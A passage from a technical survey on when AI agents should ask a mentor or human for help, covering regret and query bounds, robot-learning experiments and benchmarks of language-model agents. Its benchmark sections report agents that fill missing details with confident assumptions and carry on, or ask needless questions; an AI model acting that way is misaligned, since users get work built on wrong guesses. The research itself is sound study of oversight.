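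Kosoy's approach requires a mentor who never makes a fatal mistake, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who carries some risk, which the robot then roughly matches. Kosoy's safety check treats any action the mentor takes with positive probability as safe, whether one half or one in a million. If the surgeon occasionally slips, the check treats that error as safe too. The robot might then make the same error deliberately, as often as its sampled hypothesis recommends it. I think this is the harder condition to meet in practice, because even excellent surgeons slip.

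### Help from trial runs

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) replaces the mentor with rollouts. The learner specifies a policy and requests a record of what happens when something else follows it. After T steps, the learner's "active regret" is of order √T in a large class of multichain MDPs, and it needs only about log T rollout transitions. In small grid worlds, it outperformed R-Max and UCRL, two standard algorithms that explore without help.

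A rollout can show the learner the consequences of an action no sensible mentor would take, which a mentor's answer does not. But a rollout requires carrying out the policy, and a surgical robot would have to do that either on a patient or in a simulator that reproduces every relevant danger. Kosoy bases the argument for using a mentor on tasks where no simulation captures all the intricacies of the physical world.

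| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State space | Infinite, with n dimensions | Finite | Finite |
| Prior knowledge | Class of possible mentor policies, and a way to measure distance between states | N joint hypotheses about the environment and the mentor, and the reward of each state | Environment belongs to a certain class of multichain MDPs |
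| What the mentor must be like | Fixed policy that satisfies local generalization, not necessarily optimal | Never enters traps, and sometimes acts optimally | No mentor policy, but a source of rollouts for any policy the learner requests |
| Regret | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), relative to the mentor | T^(3/4), relative to the best policy, with T = 1/(1 − γ) | √T "active regret" |
| Queries | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^(1/4) delegations | log T rollout transitions |

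The last two rows leave out constants and other factors, which can reverse the order at realistic horizons. They also count different things, since a rollout may contain many transitions.

Plaut and colleagues write that the regret bounds in both earlier papers grow linearly with the number of states, but Kosoy's corollary has no such term. More states can still weaken the bound indirectly, by increasing t̄ or the number of hypotheses the designer needs. Their other objection, which seems stronger to me, is that an agent with a long enough horizon can eventually ask about every state in a finite state space, whereas a real robot never sees exactly the same state twice.

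Kosoy's agent asks few questions because its list of hypotheses leaves it little to learn. If the list had only two hypotheses, one yes-or-no answer would be enough to tell which was true. A designer who isn't sure that the list contains the true environment can add more hypotheses, but the regret bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. A Bayesian agent with an unlimited class of models is less likely to leave out the true environment, but a bound that grows with N guarantees nothing for such an agent.

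## Request probabilities that fade to zero

Kosoy's agent requires a short list of possible worlds. A designer who can't write one can use an infinite list instead, such as every world that a computer program could simulate, with a prior probability for each. These agents need no distance measure or recurring states, and their environments may contain traps. But they have a weaker guarantee about queries, usually only that the probability of asking tends to zero.

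### An agent that plans for the worst

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's paper has a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It also has a countable set of possible policies for the mentor. It updates its beliefs about both by Bayes' rule, and it measures the value of a plan as discounted future reward on a scale from 0 to 1. On each step:

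1. The agent ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the top ones until they hold more than a share β of its belief.
2. It finds the value of each plan in whichever kept model is worst for that plan, and picks the plan whose worst case is best. Call this worst-case value Y.
3. It samples one world-model and one mentor policy from its beliefs, and calculates X, the value of following that policy in that world.
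4. It draws a random margin Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, it asks the mentor, who chooses the action. It also asks if Y is zero, which means that every plan is worthless in some kept model.
5. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

Suppose the surgical robot's best plan has a worst case of 0.4, and the sampled surgeon would earn 0.7. The robot asks for help when the margin is below the difference, 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. If the sampled surgeon would earn less than 0.4, the robot doesn't ask. A more cautious robot has a higher β, so it keeps more models and its worst case is lower. It therefore asks at least as often from the same position.

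Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy is in the limit at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the query probability tends to zero. Both results follow from the way beliefs converge. Any world-model that keeps a share of the agent's belief must eventually agree with the truth about the policies the agent follows. The agent's worst-case estimate then approaches the real value, and a sampled mentor rarely beats it by the margin. The proof also assumes that real rewards never fall below some positive amount, so that the agent finds every plan worthless only finitely often.

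The comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap could satisfy it. Protection against traps has to come from the third result.

### Never the first to cause a disaster

Let E be an event that an action could bring about, such as severing an artery. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ))

the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model μ. The other constant, c_E, compares μ with an altered copy that is identical until E happens and then pays zero reward forever. If the copy has a hundredth of the prior probability of μ, c_E is 0.01.

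The proof uses the altered copy as a warning:

1. Until E happens, μ and the copy make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. The copy always has c_E times the probability of μ.
2. Misleading evidence can lower the probability of μ for a while, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.
3. The models that the agent discards hold less than 1 − β of its belief in total. As long as the copy's probability is above 1 − β, the agent keeps it.
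4. In the copy, any plan that begins by causing E is worth nothing. The agent therefore prefers another plan, or asks if every plan is worthless.

If w(μ) and c_E are both 0.01, the copy's starting probability is one in 10,000. To limit the chance of failure to 1%, the designer needs 1 − β = 10⁻⁶, so the robot must plan for the worst among models that hold 99.9999% of its belief. The 1% limit covers the robot's whole life, so the designer doesn't have to know the horizon. It also covers every event with a c_E of at least 0.01 at once, because only step 2 of the proof involves chance, and that step concerns μ alone.

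Nobody has to tell the robot what an artery is. The check for the event only has to be simple enough that the altered copy is also in the set of world-models. But events that are harder to check get weaker protection. If the prior probability halves with each extra bit of program, an event whose check takes 20 more bits has a c_E of about one in a million, and the same 1% limit requires 1 − β of about 10⁻¹⁰.

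The mentor can strengthen the bound by choosing the first N actions. The agent's beliefs after those N steps then serve as its prior. If the probability of μ has risen from 0.01 to 0.5, the limit on failure in the example drops from 1% to 0.02%. Cohen and Hutter mention this remedy but don't say how large N must be. That depends on how soon the wrong models make bad predictions. The remedy can't raise c_E, because uneventful surgery is equally good evidence for μ and its copy. With the same β, the limit therefore can't fall below 0.01%.

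The protection also applies to harmless events. There is an altered copy for the first use of a better suture, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably leave that innovation to the surgeon. It can still outperform her by choosing among actions that have precedents. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2. For any β, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run.

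That example also shows a gap in the guarantee. An observer of the choices will eventually become 99% certain that the coin is biased, although this would have been unlikely if the mentor had made every choice. With β close to 1, the agent probably won't make the choice that takes the observer past 99%, but the mentor may make it when the agent asks for help. Similarly, the theorem doesn't rule out a robot handing over to the surgeon in a position that she would never have got into herself.

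### Why no number of queries follows

A query probability that tends to zero does not limit the total number of queries. Cohen and Hutter write that finite bounds would be ideal, but that they knew of none for an agent's performance in general environments.

Such bounds are hard to get when the list of models is infinite. Suppose one world-model matches the truth for a billion steps and then predicts that rewards will drop almost to zero, whatever anyone does. Nothing in the first billion steps is evidence against it. If the robot still keeps this model as that point approaches, its worst case falls, while most sampled models still predict a good outcome under the surgeon. The robot therefore asks more often until the point passes and the model turns out to be wrong.

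Only finitely many models can have a prior probability above a given positive threshold, so these alarms eventually become too improbable to matter. But the alarms can fall on any dates, depending on the prior, so a limit on the number of queries has to depend on the prior as well as on T.

### An imitator that asks with the leftover probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* gives a limit of this kind for an agent that only tries to act as its mentor would. Because the agent ignores rewards, it needs beliefs about the mentor but not about the world. The paper assumes only that the mentor's policy is on a countable list. The policy may be random and may depend on the whole history.

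On each step:

1. The imitator ranks the policies by probability. It keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all those above it. At most 1/α policies can pass this test.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept policy assigns to it.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and it asks the mentor with the probability left over.

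If three kept policies assign probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50% to the surgeon cutting a piece of tissue, the robot cuts with probability 50%, leaves the tissue with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%. When all the kept policies assign the same probabilities, the robot doesn't ask.

As long as the robot keeps the surgeon's true policy under consideration, it never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than she would. The chance that it ever discards her policy is at most α/w, where w is the prior probability of her policy. So if she would never sever an artery, the probability that the robot ever severs one is at most α/w, provided that she and the patient respond the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions.

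The protection is much weaker against events that the surgeon occasionally causes. On a step where the robot asks for help with probability θ, its total probability of taking an action, whether or not it asks, is at most (1 + θ) times hers. These factors multiply over a run. If the query probabilities along some course of events add up to 10, those events can be up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as they would be with the surgeon in charge.

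### From cubes to a total

The paper limits queries through the sum of their cubed probabilities. If θ_t is the probability of asking on step t and there are |A| actions, the expected value of

θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …

over an endless run is at most

S = |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³

For a learner that sees every answer, the paper proves a finite bound on the expected sum of the squares of the leftover probabilities. But the imitator sees an answer only when it asks, which it does with probability θ, so each term gains another factor of θ and the square becomes a cube.

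Hölder's inequality converts the cubes into a total. For any T numbers between 0 and 1, the sum is at most T^(2/3) times the cube root of the sum of their cubes. The expected number of queries in T steps is therefore at most

S^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

A proof sketch in the paper gives the growth as T², but the total can't exceed T, and the full proof has T^(2/3).

The exponent doesn't depend on how many sensors the robot has, whereas the exponent for Plaut and colleagues' algorithm approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The imitator also works without local generalization.

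But when T is less than S, the formula is larger than T, so it allows a query on every step. Once T exceeds S, the average query rate is at most (S/T)^(1/3), so reducing this limit tenfold requires a horizon 1,000 times as long. The table gives S for two actions.

| Prior probability of the surgeon's policy (w) | α | Chance of ever discarding her policy | Horizon at which the query bound becomes informative (S) |
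| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | at most 10% | 960,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | at most 1% | 960 million |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | at most 1% | 500 billion |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | at most 1% | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| one in a million | 10⁻⁸ | at most 1% | 5 × 10³¹ |

With the chance of discarding her policy fixed at 1%, S grows roughly as 1/w⁴. The number of sensors can therefore matter after all, through the prior, because a rule that uses ten readings usually takes a longer program than a rule that uses one. If each extra bit of program length halves w, it multiplies S by 16 and the query bound by about 2.5.

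### How many queries the imitator really needs

The paper calls this dependence on the prior a weakness and leaves open whether a better bound exists. In simple cases the imitator makes far fewer queries than the bound allows. Suppose there are 100 equally likely policies. One is the surgeon's, and each of the other 99 differs from hers on a single step, one on step 1, one on step 2, and so on. With α = 0.0001, the imitator asks on each of the first 99 steps, rules out one policy each time, and never asks again. It makes 99 queries, or about 1/w, whereas S is 5 × 10¹⁵.

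The hidden-interval problem, in which the surgeon cuts tissue in only one of 31,600 sections, also has a finite list of policies. If α is small enough to keep every remaining possibility, the imitator asks the first time tissue from each section comes up, until it finds the one where the surgeon cuts. It avoids all mistakes this way, but it makes about 15,800 queries on average, far more than the 1,000 allowed in the earlier example.

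The paper also reports a simulation in which the mentor recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the mentor says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives about 531,000 possible policies. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't match the right probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of about 487 queries per run, and no client quit. Clients need a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

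If all the policies start out equally likely, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ here, so the theorem would have allowed a query on every step. The imitator was still very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the most probable policy gave one recommendation a probability of 22%. The imitator gave that recommendation only 11%, because it still kept a policy that did the same, though the odds of that policy were about one in four million. The simulated mentor followed one of the listed policies exactly, as the theorem requires, but a real travel agent might not.

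The imitator also requires a lot of computation, because it has to update its beliefs about the whole list and consult up to 1/α policies per step, or 10,000 if α is 0.0001. The paper suggests listing only programs that run in linear time, which makes the imitator computable but not fast. The travel agency is manageable because its policies split into 12 independent features with three options each, so the program can track 36 numbers instead of half a million.

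As with the pessimistic agent, the mentor can lead for the first N steps to raise w. If half the remaining policies confidently predict the wrong action, one answer nearly doubles the probability of the right policy. In the example with 99 near-copies, an answer barely changes that probability, because each answer rules out only one policy.

### Asking where there is something to learn

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee in response to their theorem on fatal exploration. Mentee asks for help when it expects to learn something from the mentor. It has beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and before each step it estimates how much these beliefs would change if the mentor took over for a while. This estimate, measured in bits, is the expected information gain.

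One mentor-led step may reveal nothing where ten in a row would reveal a lot, so Mentee considers stretches of every length m. Its probability of asking is the sum, over all lengths m and all delays k from 0 to m − 1, of

1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (η/m) × V)

where V is the information that it expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps with the mentor. The constant η sets how readily it asks. The delays keep up the probability of asking after a promising stretch has begun, so that the mentor has a chance to finish it. Single steps can contribute at most 1/2 to the probability, stretches of two steps 1/6, and stretches of three steps 1/12. All the maximum contributions add up to 1.

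Mentee's prior has finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If its probability of asking exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often, it would gain an infinite amount, so the probability must tend to zero. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict what her policy would earn, and its own policy eventually earns at least as much.

The theorem gives no rate, but a partial one follows from its proof. For stretches of length m, the proof bounds the sum of the (m + 1)th powers of their contributions to the query probability. By Hölder's inequality, single steps then account for at most order √T queries, two-step stretches for T^(2/3), and ten-step stretches for T^(10/11). Because stretches can have any length, this argument doesn't bound the total by T raised to any fixed exponent below 1.

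When Mentee isn't asking, it maximizes expected reward without allowing for the worst case. Cohen and colleagues concede that poor generalization could then lead it to destruction. The mentor makes its exploration safe, but the paper has no bound on unprecedented events like the one for the pessimistic agent.

They tested an approximate version on a grid of 10 by 10 cells with walls, traps and reward dispensers. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 on every later step, and a dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (±2.5 percentage points), and its probability of deferring fell slowly.

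This test favours an agent with a mentor, since the mentor never makes a fatal mistake and is easy to beat at collecting reward. Besides taking the mentor's time, asking led to random moves that took Mentee away from dispensers it had already found, and its approximate planner was slow to find the way back.

### Staffing the mentor's desk

Suppose a hospital has to decide how many surgeons to keep available for the robot's questions.

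| Agent | Limit on expected queries in T steps | What the agent is unlikely to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | None stated; the probability tends to zero | Be the first to cause an event |
| Imitator (*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*) | S^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | Do anything the mentor would never do |
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | None stated; the probability tends to zero | No bound; only its exploration is as safe as the mentor |

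With the pessimistic agent or Mentee, the hospital can't calculate how many surgeons it would need in any given year. It could measure the query rate in a trial, but a low rate in the first year doesn't guarantee a low rate in the second, because the robot may still take seriously a model that predicts a later change.

The hospital can calculate a limit for the imitator if it is willing to estimate w. Suppose the surgeon's policy has a prior probability of 0.5 and the hospital accepts a 1% chance that the robot ever discards that policy. The bound on the average query rate then falls to 10% after about a trillion steps, or about 30,000 years at one decision per second.

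Even this bound doesn't determine when the robot will ask for help. A sum of cubes below S allows the robot to ask on up to S steps in a row, at any point in the run. The bound also allows an infinite number of queries, unlike Kosoy's bound for a finite list of hypotheses, so the hospital can't plan to close the desk.

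## What experiments show about limited help

A hospital can learn little from the bounds so far about how many questions a real robot would ask or how much the answers would help. Experiments can measure both by letting an agent ask for help on some share of its steps and recording how well it performs. A trigger, meaning a rule for deciding when to ask, is worth having only if the agent performs better with it than it would by asking equally often at random times.

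### An agent that learned the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin, an error called goal misgeneralization. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ignored it. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and every other outcome earned nothing.

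The supervisor was a second agent that had learned the game on the test levels. When the first agent asked for help, the supervisor's action replaced the first agent's for one step. The experiment used 1,000 levels and compared triggers for asking at equal rates of asking.

Five of the triggers used the agent's action probabilities. One made the agent ask for help whenever its most probable action had a probability below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold from the values of this probability recorded on the training levels. With the threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked on close to 20% of steps in the test levels, so the researchers could set a budget in advance. Two more triggers used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to enclose familiar inputs in a small sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. One took the screen image as input and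 the other the agent's internal features.

All seven triggers did better than no help. The five based on action probabilities performed about equally well, but asking at random did significantly better than all five and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

With the action-based triggers, the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training. By then it had already run past the coin. Random requests came throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues suspect that this let the supervisor steer the agent before it made its mistake.

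To find out how well a trigger could perform, the researchers trained two triggers on the test levels, which a designer normally couldn't do. Both far outperformed every other method and beat the supervisor playing alone. The first took the screen as input and requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the agent's internal features as input. It requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges, where a jump could carry the agent over the coin. The agent's features apparently didn't represent the coin at all.

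### The same comparison in 19 environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, deducts a fraction α of the average reward per step for each step the expert controls, so an agent that always asks for help earns about zero at α = 1. A method's score is the area under its curve of reward against α, so it can't score well by doing well at only one value of α.

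The agent can't practise with the expert before the test, so the researchers used the training tasks to tune a trigger for asking for help. The trained agent stood in for the expert, and a deliberately undertrained copy stood in for the agent. They tuned the probability of random asking the same way.

None of the 23 methods came first in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Triggers based on action probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, in 10 of the 19 environments. That comparison may be unfair to Deep SVDD, because the paper's appendix describes it as asking when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would mean asking about familiar situations. The main text states the rule correctly, so the appendix may just contain an error.

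In the benchmark, these triggers also fell short of ones trained with the expert on the test tasks. In two mazes and one video game, the best ordinary trigger came close to the specially trained ones. In a task where the robot arm packs boxes, the best ordinary trigger scored 0.73, while the weakest specially trained trigger scored 0.83. On the other four arm tasks, the specially trained triggers scored at least 21% to 40% higher than the alternatives.

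Badly chosen thresholds explain little of this gap. When Danesh and colleagues chose each trigger's settings using its true test performance, the scores barely changed in most environments. When they replaced the trigger with a neural network trained on the test tasks, the scores rose substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. So the main problem was the information the triggers used and the simple rules they applied to it, rather than how often they requested help.

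### Robots with a preset budget

In earlier work on robot learning, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the user state a budget directly, as the share of steps on which the robot may call for help. They set it to 1% for a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The robot calls a human for either of two reasons:

- Novelty: several versions of its policy, each trained on a different sample of the data, disagree about what to do.
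- Risk: a learned estimate of its chance of finishing the task is low.

Each threshold is the value that only 1% of the states visited so far exceed. The human then stays in control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the human's and the estimated risk is low again.

The table compares ThriftyDAgger with other methods. In HG-DAgger, a human watches constantly and decides when to step in. The last column covers only successful runs, and its figures are calculated from the reported numbers of human and robot actions.

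| Method | Success alone, after training | Success with help available | Share of steps under human control, with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying demonstrations only | 24/100 | not tested | none |
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 20% |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 12% |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 14% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 12/20 | 2% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 8% |
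| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 20% |

The robot that only copied demonstrations received extra demonstrations, roughly matching the human effort that the other methods used. ThriftyDAgger's advantage therefore comes from when the human acted, not just from more data. Removing either trigger reduced its successes by 24 in 100.

ThriftyDAgger's 1% budget limits how often the robot calls for help, but not how long each call lasts. With help available, the robot called about 1.35 times in a successful run of 106 steps, but the human controlled a fifth of those steps. During training, the human controlled 42% of steps. Each of the two triggers has its own 1% budget, and together they produced calls on nearly 2% of steps.

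Hoque and colleagues also tested the method on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to route a cable around four pegs using camera images. After copying demonstrations, the robot failed all 15 attempts. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone, and in all 15 with a human controlling about 2% of the steps. The researchers didn't compare the method with asking for help at random, and they left the effect of a larger or smaller budget to future work.

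### Few supervisors, many robots

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared their method with random asking. They simulated 100 robots that shared ten supervisors, so at most ten robots could get help at once. Their rule gives priority to robots that are stuck, then to those that are uncertain what to do, then to those likely to get stuck soon. Early in training, however, stuck robots have to wait so that the supervisors can spend their time demonstrating the task.

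The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. In all three, the rule led to more completed tasks, both in total and per unit of human time, than every alternative, including random assignment that used as much human time on average. At best, its return on human effort was 8.8 times that of a competing method.

One likely reason a trigger beat random asking here but not in CoinRun is that these robots learned from the answers, in the same environment where they asked. They were uncertain where they lacked demonstrations, and an answer there improved the policy of the whole fleet. The CoinRun agent learned nothing from its supervisor, and its thresholds came from levels where the coin never moved.

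The simulated supervisors were computer programs. The rule's lead was small when two people supervised four real arms pushing a block to a target. A person may choose arbitrarily between two equally good pushes, which makes the robot uncertain about a choice that doesn't matter. SAGE, the selective-sampling algorithm described earlier, has the same weakness.

### Fixing the success rate instead of the budget

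A designer can instead choose a success rate and accept however many questions it takes. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this with KnowNo, a system for robots that use a language model to plan. For each decision:

1. The model lists four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
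4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human to choose.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the model gives "plastic bowl" 0.55 and "metal bowl" 0.35, the robot asks which bowl to put in the microwave. If it gives "plastic bowl" 0.9, the robot doesn't ask.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to guarantee a success rate. For a target of 85%, the designer chooses a cut-off that the correct option reaches in slightly more than 85% of 400 examples. If new tasks come from the same distribution, the correct option reaches the cut-off at least 85% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as long as the human answers correctly.

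The table shows two experiments on real robots. "Simple Set" keeps the most probable options until their probabilities add up to a chosen total.

| Task | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Decisions with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting food, several steps, target 75% | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Kitchen tasks, single step, target 85% | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
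| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |

The guarantee covers the plan, so a robot with a correct plan can still fail by dropping the object.

The single-step task allows a rough comparison between KnowNo and random asking, which Ren and colleagues don't make. Without help, 62% of plans were correct. If the robot asked about a random 67% of tasks and the human always gave the right answer, it would be correct on 62% + 0.67 × 38%, or about 87%, the same as KnowNo. This estimate somewhat favours random asking, because KnowNo's human chooses only among the options that survive the cut-off and stops the robot if none is right, which counts as a failure even though it may be harmless.

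With a worse model, the same target requires more questions. With an 85% target, KnowNo asked for help on 67% of the kitchen tasks when it used Google's PaLM 2 and 86% when it used the older GPT-3.5. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) reports a similar effect in a system that translates instructions into logical formulas. With a 95% target and no second model to consult, the system estimated its confidence from ten samples per decision and asked the user for help on 3.4% of decisions. With five samples, the estimate was less accurate, and the system asked for help on 4.7% of decisions. The share of formulas that needed the user's help rose from 30% to 58%.

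### Language-model agents that ask too little

In the theory, a query needs no content because the mentor sees the situation and shows the agent what to do. A language-model agent working for a user has to ask its question in words, so it must notice that something is missing and work out what it is.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models ask for help when they need it. Annotators took well-specified tasks and removed or obscured three to five critical details in each. The agent could question a simulated human, who supplied a detail only if the question was directly about it. The models solved 75–89% of the tasks with complete instructions, but only 4–24% when they had to detect the gaps themselves. In a blog post about the benchmark, Elfeki and colleagues write that the agents fill the gaps with confident assumptions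 and carry on.

Occasional failures to notice a gap could explain much of this drop. If an agent has an independent 70% chance of spotting each of four gaps, it spots all four only 24% of the time, because the probabilities multiply.

Giving agents more attempts doesn't solve the problem. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. By this measure, agents with full information solve 80–90% of tasks, but those that have to ask for it solve about 30% at best.

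Models differ widely in how often they ask for help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on three models, each run for 100 sessions on workplace tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. By then, an agent may have done a good deal of work based on a wrong guess.

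Newer models still have this problem. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits, some of whom leave requirements unstated. On tasks that involve finding information, where most of the omissions occur, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

An agent can also ask for help and still not learn enough. In *LHAW* (2026), a language model judged the quality of agents' questions on long tasks with missing information. Among trials in which an agent asked something, the judge found too little clarification in 26% overall and 31% for Google's Gemini models. Among failed trials, the overall figure was 48%. The simulated user would clarify anything the original instructions had covered, but the agents still succeeded less often than they had with complete instructions.

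### Language-model agents that ask too much

The same judge found that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. It also asked nothing in almost half of the workplace sessions. A model can therefore ask too much in some cases and too little in others, and changing its overall rate of asking would fix only one of these problems.

Agents can waste much of a question budget. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents across all models asked 609 questions, of which only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. At that rate, an agent limited to ten questions would learn of two or three missing requirements.

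On tasks that involved taking an action, whether agents asked depended much more on the user's stated wishes than on the task's difficulty. They asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the work first and in 16% when the user wanted them to proceed. They asked in 31% of cases on tasks they also failed with the original instructions and in 26% on other tasks.

The user answering the questions was itself a language model, and 9% of its answers contradicted the task. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Across attempts at the same task, four models scored higher when they asked a question than when they didn't, and five scored lower.

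*iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone assistants that have a record of the user's past behaviour. Some details missing from the user's request are in that record, and only the user can supply the rest. When the researchers added a separate clarification phase, the assistants asked more questions, found more of the missing details and completed more tasks, but a smaller share of their questions was necessary. An assistant wastes a question when it asks for something already in its records, just as a robot does when it asks a surgeon about tissue she has already classified.

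### Putting a price or a cap on questions

Training can discourage unnecessary questions by subtracting a penalty for each one. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) does this for agents that can consult a stronger model. An agent receives 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, minus a fixed penalty κ per consultation. It should therefore consult only if doing so raises its chance of success by more than κ.

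The designer sets κ by choosing a weight λ and multiplying it by the cost of one consultation as a share of the cost of consulting at every opportunity. With ten equally costly opportunities and λ = 0.5, κ is 0.05, so a consultation must add at least five percentage points to the chance of success.

This penalty replaces a limit on the average cost of consultations, so raising it has a similar effect to lowering the budget. But the penalty doesn't cap the number of consultations in any one task. The method also gives later rewards the same weight as earlier ones. Otherwise the agent would learn to put off consultations, because the penalty is immediate while the reward for success comes only at the end.

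*Ask When It Pays* (2026) uses a different formula to score agents that search for a particular object. A failed search scores zero, and each question multiplies the score for a successful search by e^(−w), where w depends on the type of question. If w is 0.1, three questions reduce the score from 1 to 0.74. To make up for this penalty, a question must raise the chance of success by about 10.5% of its current value, for example from 50% to 55.3%. Repeating a question incurs the same penalty again. Once a search is certain to fail, further questions don't affect the score, although they would still take up someone's time.

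Training can also limit the number of questions in a single message. In *Grounded in Reality* (2025), one part of the reward is at most 1 for a message with exactly one question, 0.5 for two and 0 for three or more. This stops the model from asking many questions at once in the hope that some will be useful. The reward doesn't limit the total number of questions, since the model can ask another in its next message.

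*When and What to Ask* (2026) also trains models on the content of their questions. It turns ordinary question-answering tests into conversations, with a checklist of the points the model's questions should cover. A simulated user reveals only what the model explicitly asks about.

Telling a model the penalty for asking without training it is less reliable. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested several small models on 2,291 questions each. When the penalty rose from zero to 0.1 points, Qwen3-4B should have asked for help 12.9 percentage points less often to maximize its expected score, but it asked 5.0 percentage points more often. With a reminder to maximize the expected score, Gemma-4-E4B-it asked 12.0 percentage points more often when the penalty was introduced, then 9.8 percentage points less often at a higher penalty. Larger models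 may respond more sensibly. But if a model treats the mention of a penalty as a hint that help is valuable, the designer can't use the stated penalty to control the number of questions.

### What a better signal is worth

All these results depend on how well the agent can tell which steps it will get wrong. By Bayes' rule,

share of errors caught = share of steps with a question × (error rate on those steps / overall error rate)

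The last factor measures the quality of the trigger. For random asking it is 1. Take an agent that would make 100 errors in 10,000 steps and can ask 100 questions:

| How much more common errors are where the agent asks | Errors caught | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally common (random asking) | 1 | 99 |
| 10 times | 10 | 90 |
| 100 times (perfect trigger) | 100 | 0 |

Doubling the budget with random asking catches one more error, while a trigger ten times better than random catches nine more with no extra questions. The formula treats every error as separate and assumes that a question comes in time to prevent it, but the CoinRun agent's requests at the wall came too late to prevent the error.

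If the agent's features are identical whether or not the coin is nearby, any trigger that uses only those features makes the agent ask for help with the same probability in both cases. A larger budget then increases the number of questions everywhere instead of concentrating them near the coin. The theory avoids this problem by assuming a perfect measure of distance between situations.

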